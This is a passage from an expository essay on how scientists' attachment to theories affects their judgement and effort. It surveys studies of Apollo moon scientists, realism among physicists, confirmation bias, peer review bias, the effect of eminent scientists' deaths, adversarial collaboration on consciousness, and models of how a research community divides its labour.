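Here p is the probability a person gives to each hypothesis. Someone who gives three theories of the moon's origin a third each has an uncertainty of 1.58 bits. If they later give one theory 80 percent and the others 10 percent each, the uncertainty falls to 0.92 bits. The fall is the same whether or not the favoured theory is right, so the measure can show that a scientist has responded to the missions but not that the response was a good one.

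Mitroff admits that 40 people are a small sample for generalising about science, but says that philosophers make universal claims about scientists without sampling any.

### Merton's norms and their opposites

The best-known account of how scientists are supposed to behave seems to exclude people like the three theorists. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists feel bound by. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever made it. "Communism", in Merton's sense, means treating discoveries as common property and therefore publishing them. Disinterestedness rules out using research for personal advantage at the expense of the truth. Organized skepticism means suspending judgement and examining beliefs with detachment.

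In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff proposed counter-norms to these. He argued that universalism reflects the impersonal character of science, that its counter-norm reflects the personal character, and that scientists do take account of who is making a claim. Secrecy is the counter-norm to communism. Mitroff thought science needs both kinds of norm. In a passage that Davis quoted on a library mailing list, Mitroff wrote that each norm restrains another and that "if any were unrestrained, science would probably collapse".

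Merton's account is compatible with more of this than it seems. He thought it was a mistake to look for motives peculiar to scientists, and that science is distinctive because of how its institutions control a wide range of motives. In his view, fraud is rare because other experts check the results, and there is no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest. A geologist who badly wants a theory to be true can therefore still meet the norm of disinterestedness by publishing the data and letting rivals test the theory.

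The interviews are harder to reconcile with organized skepticism if it requires every scientist to examine their own theory with detachment. But Mitroff thought that science advances when scientists test their discoveries against one another's. A field can be skeptical even if few of its members doubt their own ideas, as long as their opponents do. Hookway made a similar point about the microbiologist who had invested his savings in his own discovery.

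*The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, a later survey of both norms and counter-norms, measures only how climate scientists think they should behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. For example, a scientist who approves of detachment may still get angry at a referee.

### Realists who accept the lessons of history

Mitroff asked about commitment to particular theories, while more recent researchers have asked much larger samples about scientific theories in general. Beebe and Dellsén used a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement). Average agreement that our best theories are at least approximately true ranged from 5.0 in the history and philosophy of science to 6.0 in physics. Average agreement that scientists can do their daily work without believing theories literally ranged from 4.4 in biology to 5.4 in economics.

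The second result need not contradict the moon scientists who said that good work takes commitment, because a scientist can champion a theory while regarding it as only a possibility. The phrase "daily business" also suggests routine work, where commitment may matter less than in defending a bold new idea.

Another question was about the pessimistic induction, the argument that the failure of past theories is a reason to doubt present ones. Beebe and Dellsén report in *The Centrality of Progressive Realism to the Scientific Realism Debate* that 68 percent of the scientists agreed with it. Of these, 76 percent also gave realist answers to at least three of five other questions, including whether science gets closer and closer to the truth. So about half of the scientists in the survey (0.68 × 0.76 = 0.52) accepted the best-known historical argument against realism but otherwise gave mostly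 realist answers.

Philosophers usually treat realism and the pessimistic induction as opposing positions, but scientists' views on the two were nearly independent in the survey. The correlations between rejecting the pessimistic induction and agreeing with each of the five realist statements were only 0.11 to 0.18. Beebe and Dellsén suggest that many scientists may believe only the parts of theories that are likely to survive, though they acknowledge that some respondents may be inconsistent. The wording may also explain the result, because the question was whether history should make us "skeptical" about current theories. A realist could say yes and mean only that scientists should be ready to revise them, which is fallibilism.

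The best indicator of a respondent's general realism was agreement that scientific progress means getting closer to the truth. This form of realism is the easiest to combine with fallibilism, because someone who thinks each theory improves on the last can expect the present one to be replaced too. Popper held a view of this kind.

Beebe and Dellsén think that a single underlying disposition causes the realist answers, as extraversion is supposed to make people talkative. Thomson's objection to Spearman applies here too, since correlations between answers cannot show whether the factor causes the answers or summarizes them. Later evidence also makes it less clear what the factor would be. *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild* (Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa, 2026) reports a survey of 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. The ideas most central to their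 thinking about realism were that phenomena exist independently of our minds and that the truth of theories explains their success, whereas mind-independence had been the weakest of the five indicators in the earlier data.

The main result was still the same. The 777 scientists leaned towards realism, natural scientists more than social scientists, and most of them gave modest support to the pessimistic induction. More surprisingly, scientists in the fields with the strongest realism overall were the most skeptical about the unobservable things that their own theories describe. Perhaps they were thinking of speculative entities. A physicist might be sure of electrons but doubt particles that nobody has detected.

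### Five groups of physicists

An average can hide large disagreements within a field. Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber, in *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism* (2024), asked 384 physicists to rate 30 statements from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). They then used a computer to sort the physicists into groups with similar answers. The best solution had five groups, whose average scores on some of the statements were as follows:

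| Statement | Instrumentalists (61 people) | Standard realists (101) | Pluralist realists (79) | Moderate realists (78) | Undecided (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons exist | 56 | 96 | 95 | 86 | 83 |
| Our best theories are true or approximately true | 47 | 89 | 88 | 64 | 72 |
| The best current theories will be largely refuted in the next centuries | 67 | 38 | 52 | 50 | 58 |
| Having conflicting theories of the same phenomena is valuable | 83 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 82 |
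| We should build a collider bigger than the Large Hadron Collider | 46 | 65 | 54 | 54 | 53 |

The 61 instrumentalists make up about 16 percent of the sample. Even they gave an average score of 77 to the statement that something in the world behaves like an electron, so it is unlikely that many of them thought physicists had made electrons up.

The pluralist realists were almost certain that electrons exist and confident that the best theories are at least approximately true, but they were evenly balanced on whether future physicists will largely refute those theories. These answers are compatible if a theory can be largely refuted and still be approximately true, as is arguably the case with Newton's law of gravity. The standard realists were more confident that today's theories will last, but their score of 38 is still compatible with fallibilism, because they were asked whether physicists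 will refute today's theories, not whether they could.

All five groups thought it valuable to have conflicting theories. Rowbottom argued that realists have a reason to dismiss theories that contradict the ones they believe. The standard realists did give the value of conflicting theories the lowest score of the five groups, but their score of 75 still showed clear support. Praising rival theories in a questionnaire is easy, and the same physicists might be less generous when reviewing a rival's grant application.

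Henne and colleagues caution that grouping the answers differently might also be informative. They looked for a few underlying dimensions that would account for most of the variation but could not find them. Some physicists may not have had settled views. In the undecided group, 23 of 65 agreed both that electrons exist independently of our theories and that it makes no sense to ask whether they do. Half of all respondents, including philosophers who took the same survey, finished in less than 8 minutes and 20 seconds, or about 17 seconds per statement.

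### A theory that physicists use without agreeing what it describes

Physicists are much less realist about quantum mechanics than about electrons. In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, and over 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reproduces *Nature*'s account of the results. The survey asked about the wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate what they will observe. Of the respondents, 36 percent said it represents something real, 47 percent said it is only a useful tool, and 8 percent said it describes subjective beliefs about experimental outcomes.

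The Copenhagen interpretation, on which an unobserved particle has no definite position, was the most popular, with 36 percent of respondents. Interpretations on which quantum mechanics describes only knowledge or information drew 17 percent, many worlds 15 percent and pilot waves 7 percent. Among Copenhagen supporters, 29 percent thought the wavefunction was real and 63 percent did not. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) notes that opinions varied in every generation of physicists.

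Only 24 percent of respondents thought that their favoured interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct, while others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. Three-quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually, partly because quantum mechanics cannot describe gravity, although most thought that parts of it would survive.

These physicists had all been using quantum mechanics in their research. Like Millikan's case, but on a larger scale, the poll shows that scientists can do publishable work with a theory without believing that its central quantity is real. Renato Renner, a physicist in Zurich who studies the foundations of quantum mechanics, said that there is nothing wrong with just calculating and that "we wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me".

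Respondents who worked without a settled interpretation could still be interested in the question. Eighty-six percent of all respondents said that attempts to interpret the mathematics physically or intuitively are valuable. That figure may be too high for physicists in general, because only about 7 percent of those contacted replied, and people who care about interpretation were probably more likely to take part. Renner also described the choice of an interpretation as "a very deeply emotional thing". If he is right, physicists can have strong feelings about an answer they do not firmly believe, but the poll did not measure feelings.

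### Realism and the will to work

None of these surveys measured whether realism motivates scientists. They recorded opinions about theories, but not how hard people worked, what they produced or whether they persisted after a setback. Scientists can also be realists about a theory without being attached to it. A chemist who gives "electrons exist" a score of 100 may have little emotional stake in whether they do.

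Henne and colleagues came closest to testing for a practical effect when they asked about building a bigger collider. They expected realists to be keener, because the collider would mainly be used to investigate the basic constituents of matter. Realists were slightly keener, but the correlation was only 0.171, which means that realism statistically explains about 3 percent of the variation in opinions about the collider. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that realists are more motivated in their own research, because the question was about what governments should pay for. An instrumentalist could oppose the collider because of its cost and still spend every weekend in the laboratory.

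Henne and colleagues found that theorists were no more realist than experimenters, and Pils and Schoenegger (2024), in *Scientific realism, scientific practice, and science communication*, also found no difference among 130 physicists, chemists and biologists. This is only weak evidence against the claim that theorists need more commitment than experimenters and get it from believing that what theories describe is real. Theorists may still be more attached to their own particular theories, which is what the moon scientists were talking about.

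Physicists who had spent longer in the field tended to be more realist, with a correlation of 0.26. Henne and colleagues suggest that physicists may become more realist as they learn more, that older physicists may have trained when realism was more popular, or that realists may be more motivated to stay in academic research. Only the last explanation would support Planck's view that realism sustains scientists.

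The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because each physicist answered it only once. Suppose that 60 percent of new doctoral students are realists and 40 percent are instrumentalists. If 30 percent of the realists stay in physics but only 15 percent of the instrumentalists do, realists will make up 75 percent of those who remain. The figure will also be 75 percent if both groups stay at the same rate and three in eight of the remaining instrumentalists become realists. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to question students at the start of their doctorates and again years later, including those who had left physics.

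## Experiments and publication records on attachment to a theory

An experimenter can test how attachment affects scientists' judgement by giving two groups the same study with different results and comparing their opinions of its methods. Economists can use publication records to see what happens to a field when a scientist with a large stake in it dies.

### Guessing the laws of an artificial world

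In a game that the psychologist Peter Wason described in 1960, players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guess that the numbers go up by two. They propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, try 20, 22, 24, and soon announce their guess with confidence. The rule is only that the numbers go up. A player who tried 1, 2, 3, which doesn't go up by two, would have heard that it fits and learned that the guess was wrong.

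In *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1977), Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney used a task meant to be more like research. They had 45 students fire particles across a computer screen at various shapes, some of which stopped the particles. A shape's brightness determined whether it stopped them, but the first examples made it easy to suspect its form. Once the students had a hypothesis, they were shown pairs of new screens and chose one from each pair. One would probably confirm the hypothesis, and the other would let them test an alternative.

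The students tended to choose the screen that would confirm their hypothesis, and telling them to look for refutations made no difference. Those who looked for refutations on their own were more successful. Students who found evidence that plainly contradicted their hypothesis generally accepted the evidence and dropped the wrong hypothesis.

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that later studies generally agree with Wason that most people fail to consider alternatives and look for confirmation of a favourite hypothesis. Participants had held these hypotheses for only a few minutes and nobody's career depended on them, so people can neglect alternatives without being attached to a theory.

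Looking for confirmation is sometimes a good way to find mistakes. It fails in Wason's game because the guess is narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the rule had been "numbers that go up by two and stay below 50", a player who tried 60, 62, 64 hoping for a yes would have heard a no. In a field where most guesses fail, a scientist can learn a lot by checking cases where a guess should succeed.

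For *Consequences of Confirmation and Disconfirmation in a Simulated Research Environment* (1978), the same psychologists built a much more complicated artificial world and let a small group of students explore it for hours. Nobody fully worked out its laws, and lessons in how to refute hypotheses helped little. Students often kept a hypothesis after it had failed a test, but those who readily abandoned theirs got no further, because an early guess was often partly right and dropping it meant starting again. Tweney later recommended looking for confirmation early and refutation late, a strategy he thought the physicist Michael Faraday had followed.

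The 1978 study was small, and the psychologists did not assign students to give up quickly or slowly, so those who gave up readily may have differed in other ways. But some arithmetic supports the same advice. Suppose a scientist runs ten experiments on a hypothesis. If it is correct, each experiment has a 10 percent chance of going against it by accident, and if it is false, the chance is 50 percent.

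| When the scientist gives up | Chance of dropping a correct hypothesis | Chance of dropping a false one |
|---|---|---|
| At the first contrary result | 65% | 99.9% |
| At the second | 26% | 98.9% |
| At the third | 7% | 94.5% |

Waiting for a third contrary result before rejecting a hypothesis keeps most correct hypotheses and only about one in twenty false ones. A scientist can follow this rule without believing the hypothesis or caring whether it is true. But a scientist might dismiss every contrary result as an accident. Michael Gorman (1986) told players of a similar game that some of the answers they received might be wrong, which gave them a way to explain away refutations.

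### Scientists grading studies they agree with

In the first of two studies in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler gave 297 advanced graduate students with scientific training background material that inclined them, weakly or strongly, towards one side of invented scientific issues. The students then rated research reports, and judged those that agreed with their new beliefs to be of higher quality. The difference was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

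The second study concerned a real dispute over telepathy. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) reports that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38 and 30 percent replied, respectively. Each respondent evaluated an invented but realistic report of a "ganzfeld" experiment, in which a person cut off from ordinary sights and sounds tries to pick up a picture that someone elsewhere is concentrating on. The reports varied in whether they found telepathy and in how good their methods were, for example in how the experimenters chose pictures at random, separated the two people and kept the judges from knowing the right answer.

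Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their views. The tendency was somewhat greater among the skeptics, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In their written comments, the skeptics criticised the well-designed experiments less than the poorly designed ones, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Only about 113 people replied, and Koehler divided them among several versions of the report, so roughly ten people from each camp read each version.

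Koehler pointed out that preferring studies that support your view can be reasonable. Suppose 30 percent of telepathy experiments have a hidden flaw, and a flawed experiment gives a positive result half the time, whether or not telepathy exists. A sound experiment gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if telepathy exists and 5 percent if it does not. The table applies Bayes's rule for a skeptic and a believer, neither of whom has an emotional stake in the answer.

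| | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of telepathy before the experiment | 1% | 90% |
| Chance of a hidden flaw, if the experiment finds telepathy | 79% | 23% |
| Chance of a hidden flaw, if it finds none | 19% | 44% |
| Probability of telepathy after a positive result | 3.7% | 97% |
| Probability of telepathy after a negative result | 0.4% | 76% |

The skeptic and the believer each have good reason to suspect an experiment that contradicts their belief, just as you would suspect a thermometer that read 60°C in your garden. But the skeptic still becomes almost four times as confident in telepathy after a positive result, and the believer drops from 90 to 76 percent after a negative one. Someone whose belief never changed would be judging badly, as would someone who let the result affect their opinion of whether a described procedure was properly random. Koehler found that a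 result's agreement with the rater's beliefs affected ratings of such specific features less than ratings of overall quality, so some of what he measured was probably sensible inference.

Peer reviewers, whose judgement affects what gets published, show the same tendency. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective.

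It is unclear whether experience makes scientists less influenced by their prior beliefs. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates, although the scientists were better at noticing when an experiment's results were weak. *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* found that inexperienced researchers relied on strong prior expectations more often than the most experienced biologists did. The two studies used different tasks and sciences, so both findings could be right.

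### Separating belief from attachment

None of these experiments shows that attachment caused the bias, since people who expect a result often want it too. Expectation alone seems to be enough to cause it. Koehler's graduate students had acquired their beliefs from a few pages of reading. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. Those whose prediction the report confirmed rated its methods more highly.

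Feelings do seem to add to bias. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments they disagreed with on contentious subjects such as the death penalty, and looked harder for objections to them. Emotional conviction influenced the extent and form of this bias. People also judge morally offensive scientific hypotheses more harshly than inoffensive ones that they consider equally probable, and paying them to be accurate does not remove the difference. The debaters came to favour whichever side the organisers had assigned them, which is further evidence that a stake in an answer can distort judgement.

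The best evidence about scientists and their own field is more reassuring. Alex McDiarmid, Alexa Tullett and colleagues, in *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs about Effect Sizes after Replication Studies* (2021), asked research psychologists how large they thought various effects were before and after large projects tried to reproduce them. The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, though less than Bayes's rule would require of someone who trusted the new results. The researchers found no evidence that psychologists personally invested in an effect changed their minds less. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility (readiness to recognise that one may be wrong) changed their minds slightly more.

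This is evidence that attachment does not badly damage scientists' judgement, at least when the new evidence is large, public and planned in advance. Attachment may do more damage when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, because such evidence is easier to explain away. Personal investment also does not always involve attachment, since a psychologist who has published on an effect may no longer care whether it is real.

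### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Late in life, Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and younger scientists grow up with it, rather than because its opponents are persuaded. He was recalling disputes with Wilhelm Ostwald and others, but Ostwald fits this claim poorly because in 1908 he accepted that atoms exist, and he lived until 1932.

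Earlier tests gave little support to Planck's claim. David Hull and colleagues (1978) found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) instead examined what happens to a line of research after its most eminent scientist dies.

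Economists identified 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. For each important paper from a scientist's last five years, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic, and the economists treated these as a small subfield. For example, the algorithm found 72 papers related to a 1998 study of how yeast forms spores, which came from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. The economists compared his subfield with those around similar papers by scientists who were still alive, including one on the hepatitis C virus published in the same journal in the same year.

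They did this for 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not, and estimated the effect of a death by comparing the changes in the two groups:

effect = change in subfields that lost a star − change in matched subfields that did not

This removes anything that affected both groups, such as the general growth of science. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

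After a star died, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. The statistical uncertainty puts the true increase somewhere between about 3 and 15 percent. Most of it came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their extra papers were concentrated among the most cited:

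| How often other papers cited the new paper, compared with all those of the same year | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, excluding the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, excluding the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The outsiders worked on the subfield's main problems but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The growth was greatest among papers that did not cite the star. So while the stars lived, they probably kept some good ideas out of their fields.

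The stars may have deterred outsiders without clinging to their theories. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and only three others had edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. After a star's death, outsiders' papers increased by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero, in those of the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary deters outsiders. An outsider might fear a stubborn opponent, or might simply expect to lose a race against a better laboratory, even if the star who ran it had no attachment to any theory.

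The study therefore supports only part of Planck's saying. It shows that the death of a powerful scientist can make room for new ideas, but it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other subfields rather than a new generation, and their papers generally added to earlier work in the subfield rather than displacing it. The results may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where researchers depend on shared and very expensive equipment.

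The records are also weak evidence about effort. Outsiders who entered a star scientist's subfield after the star's death did not publish more in total, so they were moving work from one topic to another. The collaborators who published less in the subfield had lost a colleague, and often access to grants and expertise, so the records can't show whether any of them had also lost enthusiasm for a theory. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the prospect of controlling a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on. If so, removing that prospect might reduce effort, but wanting to lead a field is different from wanting a theory to be true.

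### A test designed by rivals

Scientists can ask a theory's defenders to say in advance what would count against it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this approach, which he called adversarial collaboration. Proponents of rival theories agree on an experiment for which their theories make different predictions, and neutral researchers usually carry it out.

The most ambitious example so far concerns consciousness. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and in humans it probably resides mainly towards the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of something when networks, especially at the front of the brain, broadcast information about it widely. Tononi and Dehaene both signed the plan that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published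 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The group, known as the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 of them, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Teams with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data.

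| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | The back is sufficient | The front represents it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably represented which way a face was turned |
| How an experience lasts | Activity at the back continues as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, and the front responded when it appeared but not when it disappeared |
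| Which areas act in step | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Visual areas and the front synchronise briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory, although another measure found brief links with the front |

The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and for workspace theory it was the missing response when the image disappeared. In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the response workspace theory predicted. Insensitive instruments are hard to blame, because many of those electrodes had responded when the same images appeared. Tononi's side had a better excuse for the missing synchrony, because few patients had electrodes in the early visual areas where it should have appeared.

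Neither side gave up its theory. Tononi's group argued that the results supported its claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. Dehaene stressed the brief response at the front when images appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, doubted that the challenges had "done anything to the theories" (The New York Times, 2025). In 2023 he and more than a hundred other experts had signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

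This could be attachment, but a fair-minded proponent would not have given up the theory either. The experiment tested claims about where and when consciousness occurs in the brain, and each theory's central idea could be true even if those claims were wrong. Suppose a proponent gives the central idea an 80 percent chance of being true, and gives the claim about the brain a 60 percent chance of being right if the central idea is true. Suppose also that the prediction had a 10 percent chance of failing if both were right and a 90 percent chance otherwise. When the prediction fails, the proponent's confidence in the central idea should fall to 65 percent. The probability that the claim about the brain is right, assuming the central idea is true, should fall much further, from 60 to 14 percent. A proponent could therefore reasonably still believe the theory, but not as confidently as before.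 To distinguish attachment from reasonable belief, somebody would have to record proponents' probabilities before and after the experiment.

Christof Koch, who helped to represent integrated information theory in the project, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science & Better Scientists* (2024) that scientists "invent all sorts of reasons" why data that conflict with their theories can't be right. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years scientists would have found where consciousness resides in the brain. He conceded in 2023 and gave Chalmers the wine he owed. The bet was about the pace of research, so Koch could concede it without giving up his theory.

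Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, came to think the proponents did not need to change their minds. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), Kahneman thought such projects could succeed by persuading everyone else. In that case, the method resembles Robert Wood's sealed screens for testing N-rays. It makes attachment less harmful by having other people take the measurements, and does not change the proponents' motivation. The proponents also remain willing to test their theories. Koch and Tononi co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a further joint test in monkeys and mice.

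The method is slow, however. Melloni and her colleagues began planning in 2018 and published the final results seven years later. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects are too expensive to repeat for more than two dozen theories, and that theorists can revise their theories after each one. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, so testing every pair would take 406 projects.

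### Motives and output

A few studies relate scientists' motives to what they produce. *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), by Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, used a survey in which more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates, working in American companies, rated the importance of various features of a job. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence and salary applied for more patents, while those who cared more about job security and responsibility tended to apply for fewer. People who worked longer hours also applied for more patents, but hours did not account for most of the link between motives and patents, so motives seemed to affect how people worked more than how long they worked.

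A chemist who enjoys intellectual challenge is interested in the work, and might even enjoy seeing a favourite theory fail if the failure created a harder problem. The survey had no question about whether respondents wanted a particular theory to be true, so it does not measure attachment to a theory. It also cannot show that the motives caused the patents, because success may teach people to enjoy a challenge.

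Research on passion has the same limitation. Psychologists usually follow Robert Vallerand, who defines passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, values and spends time on. A biologist could score highly on a measure of passion for loving fieldwork. Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion, which fits in with the rest of a person's life, from obsessive passion, which takes control of it, but both are for an activity rather than the truth of a theory.

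Studies of intellectual humility come closer to testing whether fallibilism weakens motivation. In *Intellectual Humility Predicts Mastery Behaviors When Learning* (2020), Tenelle Porter and colleagues found across several studies that people who more readily admitted the limits of their knowledge were also more inclined to seek out challenges and persist after setbacks. This is evidence against the idea that admitting you may be wrong reduces motivation. But the participants were mostly learning things that others already knew, whereas a scientist may have to work for ten years without knowing whether there is an answer to find.

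Julia Rohrer and colleagues surveyed 316 researchers for *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), and 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one finding they had published. These respondents were evidently still interested in research, but anyone who had quit after losing confidence was unlikely to receive the survey, so the figure does not show how often a loss of confidence ends a career. Researchers can also go on wishing a finding were true long after they have lost confidence in it.

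### How to measure the effect on effort

Researchers have repeatedly measured bias in judging evidence, often with random assignment and sometimes with working scientists. They have rarely tested whether scientists would work less if they stopped caring which theory was true. The moon scientists who told Mitroff that commitment gave them energy may have been right about themselves, but nobody has compared them with similar people who lacked that commitment. Researchers usually use computer models to study the separate question of whether a community gains from having biased members.

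An experiment would need to reduce scientists' attachment to a theory without reducing their interest in the question. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin suggested a way to do this in 1890. He thought that scientists come to love a theory as a parent loves a child, and advised them to develop several rival theories at once. He wrote that a scientist with a family of theories is "forbidden to fasten his affections unduly upon any one".

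A funding agency could test Chamberlin's method on new doctoral students in fields where two theories are in serious competition. Half the students, chosen at random, would run two projects developing the same theory, and the other half would run one project on each of the two theories, all for the same pay. Every six months the students would report how disappointed they would be if each theory failed, how much they cared about the question, and how probable they thought each theory was. The first answer would show whether the method had reduced attachment, and the other two would show whether it had also changed interest or confidence.

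The researchers would measure effort by contacting students at random times to ask what they were doing, and by counting completed experiments. They would record students who left as doing no hours, because leaving out the people who gave up would hide the effect they were looking for. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, a standard approximation is:

number of students in each group = 16 × (spread of weekly hours ÷ difference to detect)²

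Each group would need about 178 students to detect a difference of 3 hours a week, if weekly hours have a standard deviation of 10. The study would have to last long enough for some of the theories to fail, since attachment might make little difference to effort while a theory is doing well. If students with two rival theories became less attached but worked as hard after a failure as before it, Chamberlin's method would offer better judgement with little loss of effort. If they worked less or left more often, even though they cared as much about the question, that would be the first direct evidence that attachment motivates effort beyond what curiosity does.

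## Simulated research communities with stubborn members

A scientist who clings to a theory against the evidence may judge it badly but still help colleagues, who might otherwise all make the same mistake. Historians cannot tell how often this happens because they cannot rerun a debate, such as the one over continental drift, with less stubborn scientists. Modellers can make similar comparisons using simulated communities. Zollman (2025), a philosopher who develops such models, points out that an experimenter might change who talks to whom in a group of five or ten people but would struggle to do so with ten thousand.

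### Why somebody should work on the weaker theory

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory to degree 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on whichever theory the evidence favoured, they would all work on phlogiston in the morning and switch to Lavoisier's theory once the news had spread. Each chemist would be acting sensibly, but the community would have dropped a theory almost as well supported as its rival.

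Kitcher measures the cost of such unanimity with a formula for the chance that a line of research succeeds if n people work on it:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Suppose that 20 chemists can choose between two theories, that at most one is right, and that p is 60 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. If k is 0.2, the chances that somebody succeeds are:

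| People on the likelier theory | People on the other | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 64.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 77.8% |

The twentieth person on the more likely theory adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, because 19 others are already working on it, while the first person on the other theory adds more than five points. The same reasoning led Ellie, the imaginary entomologist, to the neglected hypothesis about moths, but here it is applied by someone directing the whole field.

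Splitting up is not always best. With only three chemists and the same figures, all three should work on the likelier theory. Kitcher also considers research that yields little until enough people have joined. If each theory needs ten people to realise its full potential, one dissenter raises the chance of success by less than a percentage point, while an even split raises it from 60 to 90 percent. A lone stubborn scientist is therefore most valuable in a field where one person can make progress.

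Kitcher argues that if all the chemists believed the better-supported theory, those who cared only about acquiring true beliefs themselves would have no reason to volunteer to work on the other one, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. Volunteering makes sense for someone who wants the community to find the truth. Kitcher asks whether people with "baser motives" might do more for science than high-minded ones, and says we may be grateful to a stubborn minority. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, and in the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory when the physics seemed to rule it out.

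A research community may do best with different kinds of scientist as well as different theories. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, and "followers", who build on them. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and mixed populations did best in many areas of research. But mavericks look for new approaches, which is different from refusing to give up an existing theory.

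### How agents learn from one another

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each theory is. Real scientists have to find out, and they influence one another as they do. The standard model of this process comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to cure 50 percent of patients. The new one actually cures 50.1 percent, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. A simulation runs as follows:

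1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Those who are more than 50 percent confident give the new drug to 1,000 patients, and the others give the old one.
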